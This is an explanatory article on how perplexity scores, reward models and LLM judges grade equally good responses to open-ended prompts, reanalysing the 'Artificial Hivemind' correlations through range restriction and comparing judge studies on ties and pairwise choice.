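# How automatic graders handle responses of equal quality to open-ended prompts

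## Open-ended prompts, equal quality and the three kinds of grader

An open-ended prompt is a request to a language model that has several different, similarly valid answers. A closed prompt, such as "What is the square root of 64?", has only one right answer. Asked the open-ended prompt "Write a metaphor about time", a model might answer "Time is a river that never runs back to its spring" or "Time is a weaver, and we only see the back of the cloth", and both would be acceptable. These two metaphors are made up, but their images are typical. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for 50 metaphors each, and the answers formed two prominent clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

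Having people grade such answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use an automatic grader, meaning any system that scores or compares responses without a person. There are three common kinds. A perplexity score measures how probable a language model finds the response. A reward model is trained on preferences to give each response one number. A judge is a language model prompted or further trained to rate a response or pick the better of two. Jiang and colleagues reported that all three agree less with people when the responses are of similar quality, and also when people disagree about them. The correct interpretation of this finding depends on what "similar quality" means and what each grader outputs.

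### What "equally good" means

A metaphor has no answer key, so researchers have to rely on people's judgments of quality. They either ask people to rate each response on its own, usually from 1 to 5, and average the ratings, or show people two responses side by side and count votes. A close pair is two responses to the same prompt whose average ratings, or shares of the vote, are nearly equal.

Two groups of voters can vote very differently and still produce a close pair. The table below shows invented votes, 25 on each pair, using the five options that Jiang and colleagues gave their voters. The average counts "A much better" as +2, "similar" as 0 and "B much better" as −2.

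| | A much better | A slightly better | Similar | B slightly better | B much better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 1 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Split preference | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

Most people in the top row see no difference (indifference), while nearly everyone in the bottom row has a strong view and the views cancel out (a split preference). The average doesn't distinguish the two cases, and neither do some measures of disagreement. For pairs, the main measure in *Artificial Hivemind* is one minus the winning side's share of the vote, with each "similar" vote counting as half a vote for the winner. This gives 1 − (4 + 8.5)/25 = 0.5 for the top row and 1 − (12 + 0.5)/25 = 0.5 for the bottom. Any evenly balanced pair gets 0.5, the highest value the formula allows, so the formula measures how close the vote was. The standard deviation of the votes does distinguish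 the rows, at about 0.7 for the top and 1.9 for the bottom.

Split preferences are common in the data that developers use. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two collections of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It set aside pairs on which everyone had voted for a tie or expressed only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. One prompt asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and annotators split over two nonsense poems purely on taste. The paper found that more than 75% of disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt open to two readings, so carelessness explains only a minority of them.

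### How a response becomes a grade

A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. To compute a perplexity score, a program feeds in the prompt followed by the finished response, reads off the probability of each token that the response in fact contains, multiplies these probabilities together, and scales the product for the length of the response:

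$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Here PPL is the perplexity, N is the number of tokens in the response, and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> are their probabilities, each given the prompt and all earlier tokens. A response of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token is instead an unusual word with probability 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

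Lower perplexity counts as better, so Jiang and colleagues flip the sign to make higher scores better, as with the other graders. They treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent, plausible text. That is reasonable for a bus timetable but less so for a metaphor, where one surprising word can be the whole merit of the line. In the example above, such a word more than doubled the perplexity. The river metaphor would probably score better than the weaver metaphor on this measure just because models produce it more often.

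A reward model, by contrast, gets its training from comparisons. Developers collect prompts with two responses each, record which response a person or another model preferred, and train the reward model to give the preferred one the higher number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe that number as proportional to "(some aspects of) the quality" of the text. What ties the numbers to the votes is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that response A beats response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>:

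$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the river response scores 1.4 and the weaver response scores 1.2, the difference is 0.2 and the river response's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.2</sup>), or 55%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes explicit. Adding 10 to both metaphors' scores therefore does not change the prediction. A score of 1.4 means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Training on pairs that share a prompt also does not determine how a metaphor's score should compare with a recipe's.

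The Bradley-Terry model also can't represent ties, only wins and losses. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that a third outcome requires an extension such as Davidson's model. When two responses have equal scores, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of winning. That prediction fits both rows of the vote table equally well, because half the decided voters chose A in each.

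A judge needs no training on preferences, although some judges have had it. A program fills a template with the user's request, the response and a rubric (the written criteria for a good answer). The judge then writes a score, usually with a reason, and the program extracts the score. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for grading. Both rated responses from 1 to 5, once on overall quality and once on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In pairwise grading, the program puts both responses into the template, and the judge picks one or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie.

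Whole-number ratings are coarse, and judges do not use the whole scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times per response, with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent judges matched their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. In pairs where GPT-4 preferred one response, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated that response higher 50.1% of the time and gave both the same rating 42.5% of the time. Ties fell to 27.1% on a ten-point scale, so a good part of them came from the coarseness of the original scale, and an equal rating is weak evidence that a judge found two responses equal.

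One remedy, used by Girrbach and colleagues, is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each just before it prints one. Suppose that for the river a judge puts 10% on a rating of 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5, while for the weaver it puts 20% on 3, 60% on 4 and 20% on 5. Both would most often get a 4, but their weighted ratings are 4.2 and 4.0. We can't tell from the extra decimal whether that gap reflects a difference readers would notice.

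Developers also break the rating into parts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a method for open-ended tasks in which the judge answers true or false for each item on a weighted list of criteria. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total of the positive weights. Two different metaphors get the same reward if they satisfy the same items.

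Recent training work has made the distinction between reward models and judges less clear. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a "generative reward model" that reasons in words about two responses before scoring them. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A whole-number scale from 1 to 6 has no midpoint, so the ranking score always favors one response, even if the two helpfulness scores are equal.

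### Three abilities that one question runs together

Most studies summarise a grader's agreement with people as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the grader's scores and the average human scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how similarly the grader and the people order the responses.

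The question "can graders tell apart equal responses?" combines three abilities, and a grader can have one without the others. A low correlation among similar responses is therefore not enough to answer "no".

Recognising equality means giving two equally good responses nearly equal scores. How close the scores must be depends on the grader. Any gap between Bradley-Terry scores translates into a predicted share of votes, but a perplexity gap of 0.3 does not. Malik and colleagues avoid this problem by using prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. They check whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

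Ordering responses that differ slightly in quality is a separate skill. If 55% of readers prefer the river, the grader should score it slightly higher. Correlation measures this, and so does pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader gives the higher score to the response that people voted for. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, after dropping every comparison in which the user voted for a tie. Girrbach and colleagues also leave out ties. That is sensible for measuring order, but a grader could give very different scores to responses that people call equal without doing worse on either test.

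Another task is predicting disagreement, which means predicting that the votes on a pair will look like the bottom row of the table rather than the top one. A single score per response cannot express this, however the model is trained. The model needs a second output, such as an estimate of how widely opinions of a response will spread, and Zhang and colleagues built reward models that produce one. They set a more modest ideal for ordinary reward models. When people clearly agree, the preferred response should score much higher, and when preferences diverge, the two scores should be equal or close. A model that met this ideal would not treat a split preference as a consensus, but it still could not distinguish a split preference from indifference.

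If two responses are exactly equal in quality, no correct order exists, so a test can only check whether a grader recognises equality and predicts disagreement. Pearson correlation can't be calculated when every response has the same average human score, because the formula divides by the spread of those averages, which is zero. When the averages are merely close, it can be calculated, but the order it checks depends on small differences, some of which reflect who happened to vote. A grader that gave all the good metaphors practically the same score would do very well at recognising equality but could still show a correlation near zero. Low correlation on close pairs is therefore evidence of how the grader orders responses, but little evidence of whether it treats equal responses as equal.

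### Where the grades go

The largest use of graders is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces responses, a grader called a reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model stands in for people, who could never read that many responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using a generative reward model to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. Because those responses all come from the same model, many of the pairs are presumably close in quality, and how the grader handles close pairs directly affects what the model learns. Jiang and colleagues worry that graders assign clearly different scores to responses people value equally, so that models learn to treat one of them as the right answer.

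Developers also use graders to select among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This can turn a small preference into a uniform choice, even when the grader measures the preference accurately. A lead of 0.2 for river metaphors means that 55% of readers would choose the river over the weaver. A selector that always takes the higher score picks the river every time, so the 45% who would have preferred the weaver never see it. Developers also use grades to filter training data and to route each request to the model likely to answer it best.

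Leaderboards turn grades into public rankings. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes 220 knowledge-work tasks on which a panel of judges compares models' outputs in pairs. These comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are closely related to Bradley-Terry scores. If the judges' preference for one model's style makes it win 55% of comparisons against a model whose work people value equally, the two will end up about 35 points apart on the usual Elo scale. More comparisons will make this gap look more certain without removing it.

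## What a lower correlation among similar responses shows

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended prompts, and compared the average ratings with the graders' scores. Across all 750 responses, the correlation between the two averaged .330 for six reward models, .305 for judges and .361 for perplexity scores. When they kept only responses with similar average ratings, the correlations fell, to about .10 in some subsets.

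The correlation falls among similar responses, but it would also fall for a grader that works exactly as well on them as on any others. So we need to know how much selecting similar responses would lower the correlation by itself.

### How a narrower range lowers a correlation

Taller adults tend to be heavier, but among adults between 170 and 172 cm tall, height hardly predicts weight. The link between height and weight is the same in this group. The correlation is weaker because their heights barely differ, while everything else that affects weight varies as much as it does among all adults. Statisticians use the term "range restriction" for this fall in a correlation when looking only at items with a narrow spread of values.

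The same thing happens with graders. Suppose a grader's score is a multiple of the average human rating plus noise, where noise means anything that moves the score but not the human average, such as a taste for long answers. If the correlation over all responses is r, the human average accounts for a share r² of the variance in the scores, and noise accounts for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only responses with similar human averages, so that the standard deviation of those averages shrinks to a fraction u of its full value. The part of the variance tied to human ratings shrinks from r² to r²u², while the noise stays at 1 − r². The new correlation, r′, is the square root of the first part's share of the new total:

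$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Halving the spread (u = 0.5) lowers a correlation from .33 to .17. A correlation of .95 would fall only to .84, because a grader that good has little noise. The graders in *Artificial Hivemind* have weak correlations, which shrink almost in proportion to the spread.

### The predicted fall and the reported fall

We need u to apply the formula. If the human averages followed a normal distribution, u would be about .66 after keeping the middle 80% of responses, .46 after keeping 60%, and .30 after keeping 40%. The spread shrinks quickly because the extreme responses account for much of it.

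Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of selecting similar responses, and the table shows two of them. The "tightest window" is the group of neighboring ratings with the smallest range. "Around the median" starts at the median rating and adds the nearest values until the subset is full. If the ratings followed a bell curve, both methods would select the same middle portion. The predictions, which are not in the paper, come from putting the full-set correlations and the values of u above into the formula, assuming that the graders work no worse on similar responses.

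| Grader | Share kept | Predicted | Reported, tightest window | Reported, around the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models (.330 on full set) | 80% | .23 | .18 | .25 |
| | 60% | .16 | .18 | .24 |
| | 40% | .10 | .10 | .16 |
| Judges (.305) | 80% | .21 | .16 | .19 |
| | 60% | .15 | .14 | .17 |
| | 40% | .09 | .12 | .12 |
| Perplexity (.361) | 80% | .25 | .25 | .30 |
| | 60% | .18 | .24 | .26 |
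| | 40% | .11 | .15 | .27 |

Rounded to two decimals, 14 of the 18 reported values are at least as high as predicted. The largest shortfall is .05, for judges on the 80% of responses nearest the median. With 600 responses, the standard error of a single correlation is about .04, so a shortfall of that size is weak evidence of a real difference. Perplexity's correlation with human ratings was higher than predicted, especially on the 40% of responses nearest the median (.27 against .11). The standard error there is about .06, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Perplexity may follow human ratings more closely in the middle of the scale than at the ends.

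The paper's main test used a different filter, Tukey's fences, which drops responses whose ratings lie too far outside the middle half. At the strictest setting, it kept 598 of the 750 responses, or 80%. The six reward models then had an average correlation of .21, against a prediction of .23. The correlations for individual models were also close to the predicted values. The Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 reward model fell from .46 to .35 (.33 was predicted), and GPT-4o, judging overall quality, fell from .43 to .28 (.30 was predicted). Most of the 56 perplexity scores had correlations between .24 and .30, and the prediction for their average was .25.

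These predictions are approximate. The human averages are not quite normal. At a looser setting of the fences, where a normal distribution would lose about one response in 750, the filter removed 19. Extreme ratings like these inflate the full spread, so the true u is probably smaller than assumed, which would lower the predictions further. It is unclear which coefficient the paper reports, since Pearson appears in its text and Spearman in its table captions. On normally distributed data, the choice would change the predictions by less than .01. If the coefficients are Spearman, the extreme ratings matter less because only ranks count. Applying the formula to each of the six reward models and then averaging still gives .23 for the fences test.

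The formula also assumes that the relation between scores and ratings is a straight line with equally large noise everywhere, which is harder to defend. The ratings that Jiang and colleagues released would let anyone calculate u exactly for each subset, without assuming a bell curve. A better check would be to fit a line predicting each grader's score from the human average, once on all responses and once on the similar ones. Selecting responses by their human ratings lowers the correlation but does not change the slope of a straight-line relation. A flatter slope or larger noise among the similar responses would therefore be evidence that graders do worse there.

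### Similar ratings within one prompt

Both methods in the table pick from all 750 responses at once. A metaphor about time and an advertisement for car detailing can end up in the same subset because people gave both an average rating of 3.9. Nobody chooses between these two responses, so they are not a close pair.

Jiang and colleagues also selected within prompts, keeping the most similarly rated 80%, 60% or 40% of the 15 responses to each one. This removed most of the fall in correlation. With the tightest-window method, the correlation for reward models fell from .33 to .32, .31 and .30 as the subsets shrank. For judges it fell from .31 to .27, .25 and .23, and for perplexity it rose to .41 at 60% before dropping to .34 at 40%. The paper describes its findings as consistent across selection methods, which is true of the direction for reward models and judges, but the size of the fall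 depends heavily on the method.

The remaining correlation doesn't show that graders do well on close pairs. It appears to pool the remaining responses from all 50 prompts, and selecting similar responses doesn't remove the differences between prompts. Suppose the six most similar metaphors all average about 4.2 and the six most similar advertisements all average about 3.1. Ratings barely vary within each group, but the pooled ratings still run from 3.1 to 4.2. A grader that scores the metaphors above the advertisements can get a decent correlation even if it orders the metaphors at random.

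Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect. If half the variance in human averages lay between prompts, and selection cut the standard deviation within each prompt to 30% of its original value, the overall u would still be .74. Under the formula, a correlation of .33 would then fall only to .25, compared with .10 if the overall standard deviation fell to 30%.

So the test where the correlation fell sharply mostly compares responses to different prompts, and the correlation in the test that selects similar responses to the same prompt still partly reflects differences between prompts. A cleaner analysis would subtract each prompt's average from both the human ratings and the grader's scores before correlating them. With only six responses left per prompt, the result for any one prompt would be very noisy, but 50 prompts together could give a useful estimate. Range restriction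 would still apply, so this result would need to be compared with a separate prediction of the correlation expected under range restriction.

### Responses that people disagree about

Jiang and colleagues found a similar fall in correlation on responses that divided their raters. Their main measure of disagreement for single responses was Shannon entropy, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the five options. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average exactly 3. For a response to average 4.6, at least 15 of its 25 raters must have given it a 5, so its entropy can't be near the maximum. Responses with high entropy therefore have averages near the middle of the scale, so selecting them again narrows the range of averages. Similarly, pairs with evenly balanced votes have an average difference near zero.

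These subsets are also small. As Jiang and colleagues narrowed the selection from the 120 highest-entropy responses to the top 90, 60 and 30, the reward models' correlation fell from .29 to .23, .18 and −.07. With 30 responses the standard error is about .19, so the last figure is compatible with almost no fall or with a fall to zero. The result also depends on the measure used to select responses. When they instead ranked responses by the share of raters who did not pick the most common rating, the correlations were .36, .38, .32 and .38, with no overall fall.

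Perplexity's correlation fell from .36 to .05 on the 90 highest-entropy responses. Range restriction alone could cause this only if the spread of the average ratings shrank to about 12% of its full size. That is implausible because, with ratings this scattered, chance differences in which 25 people took part already move an average by about a quarter of a point. The standard error of the .05 correlation is about .11, so chance could explain part of the drop. But perplexity may well be specifically worse at grading responses that people disagree about, which would be worth testing on a larger sample.

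### The same puzzle in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate translation systems ran into this problem earlier. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition in which people score the systems, and researchers check how well automatic metrics match those scores. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. In 2019 the organisers noticed that metrics that correlated well with human scores across all systems did much worse on the best few. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell toward zero or became negative as they narrowed the field to the top four. This seemed to show that metrics fail on high-quality translations.

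Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether high quality causes the fall in correlation. If it did, the correlation should fall in the four language pairs where the best systems were close to human translators. It fell in two of them, stayed the same in English–Russian, and rose in English–Chinese. It also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the top systems were far from human quality.

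Mathur and colleagues then ranked the systems by human score and moved a window of four or eight systems from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so that the number of systems stayed constant. They found no consistent trend in the correlation as quality rose. In German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two windows share three systems. They suggested that the correlation depends on how close the systems are in quality. When human scores can't reliably separate the systems in a subset, the order that the metric has to match is partly due to chance.

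Outliers had the opposite effect. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text rather than with a reference, had a correlation of .92 over 22 English–German systems. Without the two outliers, the correlation was −.01. The high correlation came almost entirely from giving a low score to an obviously bad system.

The precedent applies only partly to the Infinity-Chat ratings. Closeness in quality matters in both settings, but WMT typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair, so a single system could swing the result. The smallest similar-quality subset in the table above has 300 responses, which makes such swings much less of a concern. Even with the statistical problems in the WMT data, Mathur and colleagues concluded that metrics were inadequate as a substitute for human evaluation. They compared systems in pairs and counted how often a metric showed an improvement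 that people did not see and how often it missed one that they did.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) also base their criticism of *Artificial Hivemind* on a missing baseline, but for another part of the paper. They dispute three claims about the sameness of model outputs. They argue that metaphors about time do not form two clusters, because in 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. They also argue that the paper's threshold for similar responses is too low, since many pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas exceed it. Finally, they argue that the evidence does not show a need for changes in training, because rewording the prompt already raises measured diversity. They do not examine the comparison of graders with human ratings.

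### Whether equal responses get equal scores

Jiang and colleagues also worry that graders score equally valued responses very differently. A correlation can't test this, because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores.

Suppose people rate three metaphors 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. One grader scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 5, 15 and −5. Both graders have a correlation of −.5 with the human ratings, because the second set of scores is a stretched and shifted copy of the first. If both graders score clearly bad metaphors around −20, the first grader treats these three as practically equal and the second does not.

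The paper's stated goals are also in tension. One is for graders to recognise that several responses can be equally good, and another is better modelling of "fine-grained distinctions among equally high-quality responses". A grader that became better at ordering small differences might score near-equal responses further apart.

A direct test would measure the gap between the scores a grader gives to two responses to the same prompt. The researcher would collect pairs that people rated equally and pairs that people rated clearly differently, for example by a full point or more, then find each grader's typical gap in each group, ignoring which response scored higher. The researcher would also measure how much a grader's score varies when nothing relevant has changed. For a judge, that means grading the same response several times. A reward model usually returns the same score every time, so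 the researcher would have to make a harmless change, such as slightly rewording the prompt, or train several copies from different random starting points.

Here is what three invented graders might look like:

| Typical score gap | Same response, graded again | Pairs people rated equally | Pairs people rated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Grader B | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
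| Grader C | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Grader A gives equal responses similar scores. Grader B consistently scores equal responses almost as far apart as unequal ones, which is the fault that Jiang and colleagues describe. Grader C shows the same gap on equal pairs, but nearly all of it is noise, and averaging several runs would shrink it. If B were a Bradley-Terry reward model, its gap of 1.6 would predict that one response wins 83% of the votes on a pair where people are evenly divided.

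The Infinity-Chat ratings could support such a test. Fifteen responses per prompt make 105 pairs, or 5,250 over 50 prompts. The pairs in the two groups should be similar in length, since length affects many graders' scores. It would also help to use the spread of individual ratings to separate indifference from split preferences, and to report the two separately. An average of 25 ratings is noisy, so some pairs that look equal will not be. The test therefore needs either a margin of error or a second group of raters to confirm the ties.

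### The best case for the authors' reading

If a reward model's correlation with people is only .10 on similar responses, that may be a problem for training whatever the cause, because training often has to compare such responses. On normally distributed data, a correlation of .33 means putting about 61% of random pairs in the order people would. A correlation of .10 means about 53%, when guessing would get 50%. Errors on close pairs may have little effect on a leaderboard, but a training run can repeat the same small error thousands of times.

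Range restriction explains why the correlation falls among similar responses, but not why it was low to begin with. Even across the full range of quality, the average reward model's correlation with human ratings was only .33, and one of the six, Nvidia's Nemotron reward model, reached only .08. Noise in the average human ratings lowers these figures somewhat, but they are still poor for systems meant to stand in for human judgment.

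Graders may also have an extra weakness on similar responses. Jiang and colleagues plausibly suggest that graders do worse on these because the examples used to train them mostly differ clearly in quality. The comparison in the table has standard errors of .04 to .06, so it could fail to show a modest effect of this kind. The low correlation of perplexity on disputed responses may be such an effect.

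But a grader with less noise on all responses would also do better among similar ones, so the correlations don't show that graders need a specific fix for equal responses. By the same formula, a grader would need a correlation of about .76 on the full set, more than twice the average reward model's, to reach .33 on the middle 40% of responses.

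## How judges and reward models do on close pairs in other tests

Most tests of graders use pairwise accuracy instead of correlation. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect the result. But even a perfect grader can't achieve high accuracy on close pairs.

### The accuracy a perfect grader could reach

Suppose 55% of readers prefer the river metaphor and 45% prefer the weaver. A grader that always chooses the river will match a randomly chosen reader 55% of the time. No grader can do better on this pair, because the split doesn't show which metaphor a particular reader prefers. Two random readers would agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²).

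For a whole test, the highest possible accuracy is the average size of the larger side:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max(p_i,\, 1 - p_i)$$

Here M is the number of pairs and p<sub>i</sub> is the share of people who prefer the first response in pair i. If half the pairs split 55–45 and the other half 90–10, the ceiling on accuracy is 72.5%. A grader that scores 70% on that test has little room to improve, but 70% would be a poor result on pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

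The ceiling rises if researchers have several people judge each pair and test the grader against the majority. The table shows how often a perfect grader would match that majority, assuming nobody votes for a tie.

| True split | One voter | Majority of 3 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 55% | 57% | 69% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| 75–25 | 75% | 84% | over 99% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 97% | over 99% |

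Even with 25 voters per pair, a perfect grader would appear wrong on three in ten of the pairs where preferences split 55–45. Low accuracy on close pairs therefore counts against a grader only if it is well below what a perfect grader would score, and working out that score requires several votes per pair.

### Rating responses one at a time

Rating each response separately, known as pointwise grading, goes wrong on close pairs in a different way from pairwise grading.

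Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested pointwise grading on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Meta's Llama models. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared the ratings with reference scores between 0 and 1 that came with the data, and took these scores as given, describing them as proxies for true quality. The results therefore measure GPT-5's agreement with the reference scores, which may differ from its agreement with people.

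GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the scale. It gave both responses the same rating in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores were equal in only 16.1%. When GPT-5's ratings differed, they put the two responses in the same order as the reference 67.6% of the time. If each tie counts as half right, the figure falls to 55.2%.

These ties matter when a system has to pick one response. Landesberg measures how well a judge picks using "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. If random choice gave an average quality of 0.70 and perfect choice gave 0.90, a judge whose picks averaged 0.74 would have a recovery of 20%. GPT-5's recovery when choosing among the four responses was 21.0%. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

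Landesberg attributes much of the loss to the coarse ratings. But in a separate calculation with the judge's noise held fixed, rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. A 20-level scale therefore loses little if the ratings are spread across it. The problem was that 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings was between prompts, so relatively little came from differences among the four responses to the same prompt.

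A judge may give two responses the same score because the scale is too coarse to show its preference, or because it has no useful preference. The repeated-rating experiment by Girrbach and colleagues offers a way to check, because it used both a five-point and a ten-point scale. Averaged over the 12 judges, ties fell from 53% of pairs on the five-point scale to 36% on the ten-point scale. The share of pairs that the judges scored in the order GPT-4 preferred rose by 9.4 percentage points, and the share they scored in the opposite order rose by 8.2.

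The longer scale thus broke ties correctly only about 53% of the time overall, barely better than chance, but results varied by judge. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, right verdicts rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3, so it had some ability to rank responses it had tied. For InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model, right verdicts rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8. Girrbach and colleagues didn't select pairs for closeness, but the pairs that a judge ties are presumably closer in quality than average, and some may have no correct order.

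Rating each response several times and averaging also removes ties without adding much accuracy. Landesberg found that at least two responses shared GPT-5's top rating on 99% of a sample of 500 prompts. Averaging five ratings per response cut this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repetition does reduce noise, which can be large in weaker judges. Girrbach and colleagues found that some small models, including the grading model Prometheus, matched their own most common rating only 40–50% of the time.

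### Choosing between two responses

A capable judge grades better when it compares two responses than when it rates each one separately. Landesberg took 7,000 pairs of responses that GPT-5 had already rated individually and asked it which response in each pair was better, allowing ties.

| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when GPT-5 named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
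| Agreement, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery when choosing the better of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate performance because they include 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. The results on 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had rated equally, although the reference scores differed, are more informative. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores differed least and 94.1% where they differed most.

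GPT-5 could therefore often order responses that it had rated the same, even when the reference put them close together. A longer scale helped the judges in the previous experiment much less. One plausible reason is that the judge still rates each response without seeing the other, so it can't look for where they differ. GPT-5 is also a stronger judge than the models in that experiment.

The drawback is that pairwise judges also pick winners between equal responses. Landesberg doesn't report results for pairs with equal reference scores, but the published figures put a lower bound on how often this happens. GPT-5 rated both responses equally in about 4,186 of the 7,000 pairs. The reference scores differed in 3,662 of those, so both the ratings and the reference scores tied in the other 524 or so. In direct comparison, GPT-5 declared about 273 ties, including about 77 among the 3,662. That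 leaves at most 196 ties among the 524 pairs, so GPT-5 named a winner in at least 63% of them.

Part of the problem was the judge's instructions, which required it to "always make a choice" unless the responses were "truly indistinguishable". Two metaphors about time are easy to distinguish even if they are equally good, so a judge that follows these instructions literally should almost never declare a tie. The same judge might recognise equality more often if asked whether readers would have a clear preference.

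### Whether a judge knows that a choice is close

A forced choice would do less harm if the judge also indicated how close the two responses were. For 490 pairs, Landesberg asked the judge for the probability that A was better than B and compared its answers with the reference. When the stated probability was above 80%, it averaged 88%, and A was better in 76% of cases. When it was between 60% and 80%, it averaged 69%, and A was better in only 46%. Probabilities near the middle of the range were a poor guide to which response was better, although the figures are noisy because the 490 pairs were divided among five ranges.

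The probability that the model assigned to the letter "A" or "B" in its answer was a worse guide. When the model gave A more than 80%, that probability averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time.

Neither probability predicts how readers would vote. A judge can be unsure which response is better even when 90% of people would choose the same one, for instance because it can't check a calculation. It can also be certain that 55% of readers prefer one response. Testing whether a judge's 55% corresponds to a 55–45 vote would require many votes on each pair, instead of one reference score per response.

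The gap between the two highest ratings, another possible sign of a close decision, was almost always zero and had no useful relation to how much the choice could be improved. Asking GPT-5 for a range of plausible ratings worked better, since the ranges tended to be wider on prompts where a better selector would have gained more (a correlation of .26). But the ranges were supposed to contain the reference score 95% of the time and did so only 74% of the time.

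### Choosing the best of several responses

The benefit of direct comparison is less clear when there are more than two responses. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six verdicts, while rating them separately takes four ratings, and Landesberg found that the comparisons did worse. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from ratings. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from ratings.

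A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts found the opposite, with comparisons recovering 51.3% and ratings 20.7%. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. The small test's result is also uncertain, because GPT-5's ratings recovered 79.8% on its 40 prompts and 21.0% on the main 5,000. One or both sets of prompts must be unusual in some way. Neither result is strong enough to settle whether to use comparisons or ratings when choosing among four responses.

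The same study gives a real example of the pooling problem raised by the Infinity-Chat correlations. Across all responses, GPT-5's ratings correlated with the reference scores at .47. When each prompt's average was subtracted from both, the correlation fell to .27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and GPT-5 was better at recognising which prompts had good responses than at ranking responses to the same prompt.

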